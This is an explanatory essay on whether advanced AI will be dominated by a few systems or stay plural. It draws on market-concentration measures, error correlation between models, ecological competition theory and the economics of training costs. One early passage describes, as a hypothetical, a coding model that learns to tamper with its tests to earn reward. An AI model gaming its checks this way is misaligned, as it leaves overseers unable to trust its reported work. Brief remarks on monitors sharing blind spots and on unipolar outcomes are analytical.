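# Will advanced AI be dominated by a few systems or remain plural?

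## How to count AI systems, and what "dominant" and "plural" mean

Much of today's artificial intelligence runs on a small number of very large models, which their developers train once and thousands of other companies then use for their own purposes. Economists and competition authorities want to know whether a few systems will come to dominate or the models will stay varied, as they would for any industry. AI safety researchers also care because a hidden fault in a model that nearly everyone uses could appear nearly everywhere at once, while a fault in one of many different models would leave the others working. However, regulators can inspect a few developers more thoroughly than they can inspect hundreds.

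People who disagree about whether a few AI systems will dominate are often counting different things. Some count companies and others count models, and the two totals can be very different.

### Foundation models, alignment and oversight

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers train a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights) on an enormous quantity of text, images or sound. The training exercises, such as guessing a missing word, come from the data itself, so nobody has to label it by hand. This produces a base model with broad abilities that isn't specialised for any particular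 task. In fine-tuning, someone trains the base model a little further, on examples from one field or with rewards for the kind of answer people prefer.

The two stages differ greatly in cost. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that pre-training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A company that adapts an existing model avoids most of that cost.

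Models also differ from the products built on them. ChatGPT, for example, is a product in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. A retailer's customer-service chatbot may run on another company's model, and the retailer's customers may never learn whose. The number of AI brands people see is therefore a poor guide to the number of models in use.

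*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that a developer recovers the cost of a foundation model only if people use it repeatedly. An improvement or a defect in the model can then reach every product built on it. Bommasani and colleagues called this narrowing of the field "homogenization". It was already happening by 2021, when almost all of the best language-processing models were derived from a few base models, such as Google's BERT.

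Safety researchers worry most about defects in alignment. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and they leave open whether these are the developer's, the user's or society's. Misalignment is different from incompetence. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model learns to tamper with the tests. The model is able to program, but it has learned the wrong aim, and a more capable model with the same aim would do more damage.

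Oversight is how people notice and correct such behaviour. Testers probe a model before release, and monitoring software inspects it while it runs. A person must approve some actions before the system takes them, which is called keeping a human in the loop. Auditors check whether the developer follows its own rules or the law's. Some monitors are also AI models, so it matters whether they have the same blind spots as the models they watch.

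### Owners, families and behaviour

There are at least three reasonable ways to count AI systems. The first is to count owners, meaning the organisations that control the models. The second is to count model families, meaning groups of models that descend from the same base model or belong to one developer's line. The third is to count patterns of behaviour, so that two models that respond to nearly everything in nearly the same way count as one, whoever made them.

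Owners are the easiest to count, but counting them can mislead the most. In January 2026, Google and Apple jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would build on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). Those models and Gemini have two owners but, on this definition, belong to one family. How similar the resulting products are depends on how much Apple changes.

Families are harder to trace, except where developers publish the lineage. Many do so on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranges the 1.86 million models on the site into family trees. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives, many by outside developers, across five generations. Five of the base model's eighteen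 direct derivatives are fine-tunes. The other thirteen are quantisations, copies that store the same parameters less precisely to run on cheaper hardware.

These family trees can miss links created by distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's ability without containing any of its parameters. If the two models belong to different companies, a family tree would show them as unrelated.

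Whether models fail together depends on how they behave, and ancestry predicts behaviour only loosely. Laufer and colleagues found that related models resemble each other, but they compared the models' published descriptions (licence, language, type of task), which reveal little about how two models would answer the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Two of the models, text-unicorn from Google and palmyra-x-v3 from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. So close a match looks more like a common origin than a coincidence, but an outsider cannot tell whether to count the models as one family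 or two.

Every combination of the three counts is possible, though some of the examples below are hypothetical.

| Owners | Families | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Alike | A developer serves identical copies of one model to all its customers |
| One | One | Different | A developer fine-tunes one base model to read X-rays, and again to write code |
| One | Several | Alike | A developer distils its main model into a second line that it trained separately |
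| One | Several | Different | Google's Gemini, which writes text, and its AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins |
| Several | One | Alike | Different people publish quantised copies of Granite 3.1 |
| Several | One | Different | A hospital and a law firm each fine-tune Granite 3.1 on their own records |
| Several | Several | Alike | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, to a large degree, when they forecast events |
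| Several | Several | Different | Rival developers train unlike models, and each keeps many users |

The forecasting example comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found that these three models, from three competing developers, tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction.

A **monoculture** is a state in which most deployed systems share the same model or behave in nearly the same way, whoever sells them. The last row of the table describes the opposite, a **plural ecosystem**, in which several systems differ in owner, origin and behaviour and each has a substantial share of use. Most real arrangements will fall between the two. "Dominant" is ambiguous because one owner, one family or one pattern of behaviour can account for most of the use while the other two counts stay high. A claim that AI is "dominated by a few systems" is therefore incomplete without the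 unit being counted.

### Shares and the effective number of competitors

A simple count is too crude, since a market with one giant and nine tiny rivals is very different from a market with ten equal firms. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives large shares disproportionate weight. The index runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000, for a single firm with the whole market.

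Take four developers with shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent:

50² + 30² + 10² + 10² = 2,500 + 900 + 100 + 100 = 3,600

An HHI of 3,600 is easier to interpret when converted to the effective number of competitors, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. If a market has *n* equal firms, each has a share of 100/*n* percent, so the HHI is *n* × (100/*n*)² = 10,000/*n*. The effective number is therefore 10,000 divided by the HHI. Here it is 10,000 / 3,600, or about 2.8, although the market has four developers. Dividing the HHI by 10,000 instead gives the probability that two uses of AI picked at random from this market rely on the same developer, which here is 0.36.

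In merger cases, the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classifies a market as "highly concentrated" if its HHI is above 1,800. That threshold corresponds to an effective number of about 5.6, so a market of five equal firms (2,000) is above it and a market of six (1,667) is below it. In a highly concentrated market, the department presumes that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points to the HHI. A merger of the two smallest developers in the example would add 200. The FTC, which shares merger review with the department, has confirmed that these 2023 guidelines remain in effect. The threshold is a convention, and it was not chosen to assess the risk of simultaneous AI failures. The agencies raised it in 2010 and later returned to the earlier figure.

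The same arithmetic works for any unit, but the choice of unit can matter more than anything else. Suppose that, in the same market, the developer with 30 per cent and one of the two with 10 per cent have built their products on the largest developer's model. The effective number by owner is still 2.8. By model family, however, the shares are now 90 and 10, so the HHI is 8,200 and the effective number is 1.2. If the last developer's independently trained model also behaves almost exactly like the others, then there is only one system by behaviour. Counting by family can also raise the effective number. If all four developers work independently and the largest splits its business evenly between two unrelated families, the number rises to about 4.3.

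The same choice arises with real data, where a download of a model that one developer adapted from another's base can be credited to either developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which studied the download history of Hugging Face, treats both ways of counting as valid and uses each for different purposes. The choice matters in practice because many intermediaries now repackage other people's models. Among models from the year to August 2025, one of these repackagers, lmstudio-community, had the largest share of downloads of any account, at 16.4%. The most popular single model, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8%.

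Downloads measure use only indirectly. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers revenue, web traffic and the volume of text that models process as alternatives, and concludes that data that cover the whole market and allow comparison are hard to find. If a bank downloads an open-weight model once and runs it on its own machines all year, its use would count as one download, with no web traffic and perhaps no revenue for the developer.

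### Errors that coincide

Researchers check whether two models behave alike by giving both the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Market shares can't show this. In the invented test below, each question has four options, and wrong answers are in bold.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | C | A | D | B | A | D |
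| Model A | B | **A** | A | C | **B** | A | D | **C** | **C** | D |
| Model B | B | **A** | A | C | **B** | A | **B** | B | **D** | D |

Each model gets four questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, model B would fail on about 40 per cent of the questions that model A fails on, and both would be wrong on 1.6 questions out of ten on average (0.4 × 0.4 × 10). They are both wrong on three questions (2, 5 and 9). This excess over chance is called **error correlation**. On the usual scale, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions, this pair scores about 0.58. Ten questions are far too few to establish anything about real models, and studies use hundreds or thousands.

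The overlap makes one model less useful for checking the other. Model B gives the right answer on only one of model A's four mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, it would have done so on two or three.

Kim and colleagues use a stricter measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the table, the models do so on two questions out of three. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The measure excludes questions that either model answers correctly because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Raw agreement would therefore make any two good models look like copies.

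### Unipolar and multipolar outcomes

Writers on the long-run future of AI also use the terms **unipolar** and **multipolar**, which are easy to confuse with the counts above. In a unipolar outcome, one AI system or its owner has enough power to get its way even if everyone else combines against it. In a multipolar outcome, several systems or owners have substantial power and none can overrule the rest.

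"Dominant" and "plural" describe power here, and market share is weak evidence of power. A company could supply most of the world's chatbots and still have to obey the governments of the countries where it sells them. Another developer could have few customers but a far stronger model that it uses only internally. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about such systems.

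The number of powers also doesn't determine how alike the systems are. In a unipolar world, a single government could run hundreds of AI systems that it had trained in different ways. Twenty rival states could instead each run a lightly modified copy of one open-weight model. That world would be multipolar, and no single state could dictate to the others, yet one hidden flaw might disable or corrupt all twenty systems in the same week. It is disputed whether that flaw could be misalignment itself. Having more owners protects against one of them abusing its power, but it protects against a shared flaw only to the extent that their models differ.

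Two questions therefore need separate answers. Which forces decide how many developers survive? And which forces decide how much the survivors' models differ?

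## When competing species exclude one another and when they coexist

Ecologists have studied similar questions for about a century: why one species sometimes drives out another that lives on the same food, and how different two species must be to coexist. Their theory is precise enough to show which assumptions lead to which outcome, so we can check how much of it applies to AI companies and their models.

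### Gause's experiments

In the early 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause tested whether two species could share a constant food supply indefinitely. *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes how he grew *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in glass tubes with only one kind of food and nowhere to hide. Each tube held five cubic centimetres of salt solution and a measured dose of bacteria, which could not multiply there. Every day he replaced the liquid and the bacteria, and took out a tenth of the contents to count the animals.

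When Gause grew each of his two main species alone, its population rose to a ceiling and stayed near it. On the sparser of two diets, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. He compared volumes because a *P. aurelia* is less than half the size of a *P. caudatum*.

When he put the two together, both grew for about five days, until the tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. A unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so the mixture ate as much as 65 + (25 × 1.64) = 106 units of *P. aurelia*. That is almost exactly the ceiling for *P. aurelia* alone, so there was no spare food. From then on, one species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. caudatum* died out.

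The daily count helped decide which species won, because Gause removed a tenth of the animals each time. The rest multiplied to fill the gap, and *P. aurelia* multiplied faster. But Gause and two colleagues later found that waste from the bacteria in these tubes had been slowing the growth of *P. caudatum*. Without those bacteria *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better, so either could win depending on the conditions.

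In Gause's *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936), a different pair, *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria*, coexisted in tubes that contained yeast as well as bacteria. The bacteria floated in the upper liquid and the yeast sank. Both species could live anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* was better at eating the bacteria and *P. bursaria* at eating the yeast. Their numbers settled into stable proportions, but some starting mixtures failed to stabilize because *P. aurelia* is sensitive to the waste products of *P. bursaria*.

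Separate food may not be the whole explanation. *P. bursaria* gets sugars from green algae living inside its cells, which experimenters can remove. In *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, which used different competitors from Gause's, *P. bursaria* coexisted with a rival bacteria-eater when it had its algae, but one species excluded the other when it didn't.

### Hardin's principle

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant that if two populations don't interbreed, live in the same territory and occupy the same niche (the set of resources and conditions a species depends on), the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin thought one would always multiply faster, since no two growth rates in the real world are exactly equal.

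He illustrated this with a savings bank that pays one of its two depositors 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what they have. Eventually the second depositor has all the money. The confiscations stand for the limited food supply, and the interest rates for the speed at which each species multiplies.

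Hardin admitted that no experiment on its own could refute the principle. If two apparently identical species go on living together, a believer can always suppose that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also can't test in isolation, and argued that ecologists should judge the whole theory it belongs to. The ecologist L. C. Cole objected in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960) that a "trite maxim" like this could lead people to neglect important evidence. His worry is fair if ecologists infer the niche difference only after seeing the species coexist, but it has less force if they measure the difference beforehand and use it to predict the result.

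Even when one species will exclude another, it can be hard to predict which will survive. Hardin described the work of Thomas Park, who kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the survivor varied, however carefully Park controlled those conditions.

### Three outcomes from two equations

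The standard model of competition comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked it out separately in the 1920s and 1930s. For two species with populations N₁ and N₂, the growth rates are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂]

Here r is how fast a species multiplies when it has plenty of room, and K is its carrying capacity, the population at which it levels off when alone. The competition coefficient a₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1's growth, compared with that of one more individual of species 1. If it is 0.5, two individuals of species 2 slow species 1's growth as much as one more individual of species 1 would.

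These coefficients depend on the environment as well as the species. In an earlier experiment, Gause grew two yeasts that stopped growing when alcohol built up. Without oxygen, a unit of the first yeast held back the second about three times as much as a unit of the second yeast did. With some air in the tubes, the figure fell to 1.25.

Suppose species 1 has a carrying capacity of 100, species 2 has a carrying capacity of 80, and the two competition coefficients are equal. We can find out what happens by introducing a few individuals of one species into a habitat the other has filled. The newcomers will increase only if the number of residents, multiplied by the competition coefficient, is less than the newcomers' carrying capacity.

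| Both coefficients | A few of species 2 among 100 of species 1 | A few of species 1 among 80 of species 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 = 50, below 80: they increase | 0.5 × 80 = 40, below 100: they increase | Both survive |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 = 90, above 80: they die out | 0.9 × 80 = 72, below 100: they increase | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 × 100 = 150, above 80: they die out | 1.5 × 80 = 120, above 100: they die out | Starting numbers decide |

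With coefficients of 0.5, both populations stop growing when N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 80, which gives 80 of species 1 and 40 of species 2. The total of 120 is more than either could reach alone, because the two species use partly different resources.

With coefficients of 1.5, each species harms the other more than it harms itself, and whichever starts far enough ahead wins. If both multiply at the same rate, species 2 must start with more than 3.5 times as many individuals as species 1 to win, because its carrying capacity is lower. If the carrying capacities were equal, any lead would be enough. An early lead can similarly decide the winner in markets with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

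### Niche overlap and fitness

The ecologist Peter Chesson developed this test of a few newcomers into a general theory of coexistence. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, gives its condition for two species: each must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. A little algebra turns this into a single expression:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

The niche overlap, ρ (rho), measures how far the two species depend on the same resources, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂, measures the overall competitive advantage of species 1 apart from any difference in niche. In the equations above, ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁) and κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂) × √(a₂₁/a₁₂). When the two coefficients are equal, as in the table, ρ equals their shared value and the fitness ratio is 100/80 = 1.25.

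With an overlap of 0.5, the fitness ratio has to lie between 0.5 and 2. It does, so both species survive. With an overlap of 0.9 it has to lie between 0.9 and 1.11, and 1.25 is too high, so species 1 takes over. Both results match the table. (With coefficients of 1.5 no ratio can satisfy the condition, and ρ no longer makes sense as an overlap, since it is above 1.)

Two kinds of change therefore help species coexist. A **stabilising mechanism** reduces niche overlap, as when a second food becomes available and each species specialises in one. An **equalising mechanism** brings the fitness ratio closer to 1. Suppose the overlap is still 0.9 but the carrying capacity of species 2 rises from 80 to 95. The fitness ratio falls to 1.05, which is inside the range for coexistence, so the species coexist with populations of about 76 and 26.

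That worked only because the species' niches still differed slightly. If the niches overlap completely, the permitted range shrinks to exactly 1, and making the species more equal only delays the exclusion. The delay can be long, as in Hardin's example of a bank where two depositors start with equal sums. If they earn 2 and 3 per cent a year, one will have a hundred times as much as the other after about 470 years. At 2 and 2.01 per cent, this takes about 47,000 years. Nothing helps the poorer depositor catch up, whereas a stabilising mechanism helps whichever species is losing, because its own food becomes less crowded as it becomes rarer.

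In 2001 the ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed a "neutral theory" in which all species competing for the same resources are exactly equal. Every individual has the same chance of giving birth, dying, migrating or founding a new species, whichever species it belongs to (Azaele, Suweis and colleagues, 2015, *Statistical Mechanics of Ecological Systems*). Population sizes therefore drift at random. In a closed community one species eventually takes over by luck, and its chance of doing so equals its starting share of the community. Variety lasts only because new species keep arising or arriving from elsewhere.

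Neutral theory reproduces some real patterns well, such as how many species in a tropical forest are common and how many are rare. Many ecologists still consider it unrealistic, and Azaele and colleagues point out that theories in which species do differ can produce the same patterns. A better test would be whether a species that becomes rare tends to recover. It should if separate niches protect it, but under neutral theory it is as likely to decline further as to recover.

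In 1967 Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins argued that there is a **limiting similarity**, beyond which two species are too alike to coexist. They pictured species arranged along a line, for example by the size of their prey, with closer species competing more strongly. Later work found that there is no universal minimum difference, because the limit depends on how competition weakens with distance along the line. Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009), in *Species competition*, show that if competition falls off steeply from the start, even very close neighbours can coexist. If it stays almost constant over some distance and then drops sharply, the survivors end up spaced at about 1.4 times that distance. A small difference does not help in that case, because a species competes almost as hard with its neighbours as with its own kind. In some versions of the model, tight clusters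 of similar species survive, with wide gaps between the clusters.

### What the competitors use up

The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how much one species harms another but not why. The ecologist David Tilman explained how the harm arises when species compete by using up the same resource. *High predictability of direct competition between marine diatoms under different temperatures* defines R* ("R star") as the lowest concentration of a resource at which a species can maintain its numbers. The species with the lowest R* should win. Suppose one kind of alga can survive on two micrograms of phosphate per litre and another needs three. The first will keep growing until only two micrograms are left, and the second will starve, even if it grew faster while phosphate was plentiful.

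More species can survive when there is more than one resource. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* gives Tilman's two rules for coexistence: a different resource must limit each species, and each species must consume more of the resource that limits it most. If one alga runs short of phosphate and another runs short of silicate, and each mainly uses up the resource it lacks, each holds back its own growth before it starves the other.

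The evidence for the R* rule is fairly good. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75 per cent of tests supported Tilman's predictions. According to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, most of the tests involved grassland plants or phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in lakes and seas, because other organisms are harder to test.

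Phytoplankton are also the best-known problem for the theory. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked how dozens of species could share the same well-mixed water when they all need light and much the same few, often scarce, nutrients. Under the exclusion principle, we would expect only one species to survive.

Hutchinson thought that many species of algae coexist mainly because the water keeps changing. He compared the time one species needs to exclude another with the time the environment takes to change significantly. Bacteria multiply so fast that exclusion may be over before conditions change. Birds and mammals breed so slowly that the winner has to cope with every season. Algae fall in between, with generations of days or weeks, so conditions may stop favoring the leading species before it has eliminated the others.

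He also saw a problem with this explanation. If species were always rising and falling, some should die out by bad luck, yet mud from the bottom of one pond showed that the same algae had lived there together for centuries or longer. He therefore considered other explanations:

- **Predation.** If a predator keeps down one species and leaves its competitor alone, both may survive.
- **Space.** Open water seemed to him too well mixed to offer many niches. But lake beds and shores are much more varied, and algae from there may keep restocking the water above.
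- **Help between species.** Some algae need vitamins that other algae release, so a strong competitor may depend on a weaker one.

Hutchinson doubted that predation and mutual help could account for dozens of species without a changing environment.

Changing conditions don't guarantee coexistence either. Stevenson simulated two species of forager on a grid of 2,500 cells, identical except that one bred more readily. In a constant environment, the faster breeder eliminated the slower one in every run, after an average of 654 or 1,223 generations, depending on how fast it bred. When Stevenson added summers and winters, the two could coexist, in some runs for more than a million generations, but only within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates. Seasons helped because the slow breeders carried more stored food into winter, while the fast breeders recovered more quickly in spring.

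### Which assumptions hold for AI developers

Hardin himself applied the competitive exclusion principle to business. He argued that a company that doubts it can win an unrestrained contest will form a cartel with its rivals or sell a slightly different product, and that governments pass antitrust laws to stop the contest from ending in a monopoly. But according to Simha (2022), Hardin had justified the principle partly by appealing to mainstream economics. The resemblance between species and companies is therefore weak evidence that the theory fits both, and each of its assumptions is worth checking separately.

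The theory depends on a limiting resource, which one competitor can use up, leaving others without it. Users are a poor candidate because a person can use several chatbots on the same day, which economists call multihoming, whereas a bacterium eaten by one *Paramecium* can't be eaten by another. Revenue seems the best candidate because customers can spend the same money only once. Computing power is also plausible while chips are scarce, since a chip training one developer's model can't train another's at the same time.

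Tilman's rules suggest that two developers could coexist if one's growth was limited by customers and the other's by chips. But chips cost money, so a developer with more customers can also buy more chips, and the two may in effect be one resource. These resources aren't fixed, either. Gause put the same amount of food in his tubes every day, whereas the AI market is growing, so a developer can lose share for years while its sales still rise.

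Unlike *P. caudatum*, which could not copy the faster growth of *P. aurelia*, AI developers can copy one another by hiring each other's staff, reading published research or using distillation. Copying brings the followers' abilities closer to the leader's, an equalising effect that favours coexistence, but it also makes their products more alike, which increases niche overlap and makes coexistence harder. It could therefore keep more developers in business for a while and leave their models less varied.

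Companies can also choose their niches. A developer that is losing the contest for general chatbots could turn to hospitals or banks within months, while a species might need thousands of generations to adapt to a new food. This makes coexistence easier, but the leader can move into the same niches just as freely. Trade-offs, such as the one between catching floating bacteria and gathering yeast from the bottom, usually protect species in separate niches. A general model may face a much weaker trade-off, because its owner can adapt it to a new field for a small fraction of its training cost.

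Suppose the two species that coexisted at 80 and 40 are developers, and developer 1 adapts its general model to developer 2's speciality, which raises its effect on developer 2 from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. At full size, developer 1 now takes up 0.9 × 100 = 90 units of room, more than the 80 that developer 2 could fill on its own. Developer 2 goes out of business, although it is no worse at its speciality than before.

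The equations for competing species have no equivalent of a company takeover. A takeover immediately reduces the number of owners, even if both companies were thriving. The buyer may then keep both AI models or withdraw one, and that choice affects the variety of models more than the takeover itself does.

A species cannot keep growing while it takes in less food than it needs, but a developer can, as long as investors or a profitable parent company cover its losses. The closest equivalent of R* is the lowest price at which a developer can cover its costs. In a market with one kind of customer, the developer with the lowest such price should outlast the rest. But a subsidised developer can charge less than its costs and drive out a more efficient, unsubsidised rival. Market shares during a period of heavy losses are therefore poor evidence of who would survive without subsidies.

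Hutchinson's comparison of two speeds is easier to apply. If better models appear every few months and customers take years to switch, the lead could change before any developer has been driven out. However, it would have to pass between different developers, as the advantage passed between Stevenson's foragers with the seasons. A rapid series of new models from the same developer would only strengthen its position.

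Whether two systems occupy different niches is also a separate question from whether they behave differently in ways that matter for safety. A hospital's model and a law firm's model could coexist indefinitely because they do different work, but still share a fault if both are fine-tunes of the same base model. Two rivals' independently trained models might have quite different faults, but if the rivals compete for exactly the same customers, the theory predicts that one of them will eventually disappear.

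## Costs and feedback loops that favour a few developers

A developer has to train a model before it can sell anything, and training costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that each answer then costs relatively little to produce.

Suppose training a model costs $500 million and each answer costs one cent to produce. A developer that sells 10 billion answers must charge six cents each to break even, while one that sells 100 billion needs to charge only 1.5 cents. This is an economy of scale. Developers can also benefit from an economy of scope, because the same model can edit prose, check computer code and plan holidays, which spreads the training cost over several markets.

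Costs and feedback loops both give large developers an advantage, but how many developers can survive also depends on the size of the market and how hard they compete on price.

### How many developers a market can pay for

Economists usually model this in two steps. First, each firm decides whether to pay an entry cost. This is a sunk cost, meaning that the firm must spend it before selling anything and can't recover it on leaving. Then the firms that entered choose how much to sell, and the price falls as their total sales rise. In AUEB's *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, demand is a straight line and running costs are zero. Each of *n* identical firms then earns S/(n + 1)², where S is the size of the market. Firms keep entering until this profit only just covers the entry cost, F, so:

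n + 1 = √(S/F)

A market of size 100 with an entry cost of 4 has room for four firms, one fewer than the square root of 100/4. Each earns 100/25 = 4, just enough to cover the entry cost, and a fifth firm would cut everyone's profit to about 2.8. If the entry cost falls from 4 to 1, the square root becomes 10 and there is room for nine firms. Making the market four times as large instead would have the same effect.

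The number of firms grows more slowly than the market because each newcomer takes some customers and pushes down the price. The economist Glenn Ellison explains in an MIT lecture that if the market and the number of firms both doubled, each firm would have as many customers as before but earn less from each. The exact formula depends on how customers respond to prices. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, uses a different demand curve and gets n = √(S/F), so four firms would become eight instead of nine.

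Having only a few firms can be best for firms and customers together. In the Athens notes, an entry cost of 1/64 of the market's size attracts seven firms, although three would be best. Most of a newcomer's sales come from its rivals' customers, so the last few firms spend a lot on entry and add little. For AI, this would mean several developers paying for much the same training run. But the calculation leaves out any value from having models that fail in different ways, so it doesn't show how many developers would be best for safety.

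### Near-identical products sold on price

If the products are identical and customers buy the cheapest, the market has room for only one firm. If two developers have equally good models that cost one cent per answer to run, each gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches one cent, and then neither can recover its training costs. A second developer that foresees this will stay out of the market.

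Korinek and Vipra thought the market in late 2024 was close to this kind of competition. When people compared answers from the two top-ranked models without a fixed set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o had about a 55 per cent chance of being preferred to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Yet several developers stayed in the market, probably because investors were willing to fund losses in the hope of later profits. The products may also have been less interchangeable than this result suggests.

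Differences in quality don't always allow more firms to survive. Ellison describes a result by Avner Shaked and John Sutton about markets where everyone would choose the best product if all products sold at cost. Only a limited number of firms can survive in such a market, even if entry costs almost nothing, because competition pushes prices towards cost and customers then abandon the weaker products. If higher quality is expensive to supply, customers differ in the quality they prefer, and many more firms can survive.

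Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a company that sorts millions of emails may prefer a cheaper, less capable model. If running costs fall so far that such companies no longer bother to economise, most of them might move to the best model. Developers would then compete for more of the same customers.

### When spending grows with the market

In the entry formula, the cost of entry is given, like the cost of a steel plant of the smallest efficient size. Sutton called this an exogenous sunk cost and contrasted it with endogenous sunk costs, which firms choose, such as spending on research or advertising to make their products more attractive. A better product brings in more money in a larger market, so firms there spend more on improving their products, and a newcomer has to match that spending.

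Suppose the market in the earlier example grows from 100 to 400 and the cost of a competitive model rises from 4 to 16. The ratio of market size to cost is still 25, so the market still supports only four firms. If the market instead doubles while the cost rises 3.5 times, n + 1 falls to about 3.8, and only two firms can cover their costs.

Sutton's theory predicts a minimum level of concentration for an industry, not the exact number of firms. There is fairly good evidence for it from other industries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that the minimum was higher in industries with endogenous sunk costs, and fell more slowly as those markets grew.

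AI training looks like an endogenous sunk cost, an unrecoverable expense whose size developers choose when they decide how much computing power to use. They have unusually good reasons to expect a return, because "scaling laws" let them predict roughly how much a model will improve with more computing power. This cost stops favouring a few developers if further spending no longer produces improvements that customers will pay for, or if rivals can copy the improvements cheaply.

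### What training costs now

Training costs have risen steeply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), training programmes for the leading models of 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and projections for late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion.

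The research group Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run for leading models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. Such estimates usually leave out trial runs, so they understate what a newcomer would have to spend. Forecasts, however, can be too high. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an April 2024 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Either costs grew more slowly than he expected, or his figure included expenses that the later estimates leave out.

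Spending on data centres and other equipment is far larger. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and gives a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. These figures can't be used directly in the entry formula because they cover all capital investment, including equipment used to serve customers rather than train models. Data centres are also less of a sunk cost than a training run, because a developer that gives up can rent out its chips but can't recover the months of computing used to train an unsuccessful model.

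Catching up is much cheaper than leading. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that by 2026 a developer could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million on training R1, which was about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1. Even if that figure leaves out earlier experiments, it suggests that followers can avoid much of the leaders' cost. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, an increase we would expect if the cost of entry below the top level had fallen.

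The formula may therefore give two answers, a small number for the most capable models and a larger one for the rest. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a hypothetical future in which a few developers sell expensive models for the hardest work, while open-weight models, which cost about a thousandth as much to develop, handle routine tasks. Whether this happens depends on how many customers will be satisfied with a model that is no longer the best.

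### Learning from customers

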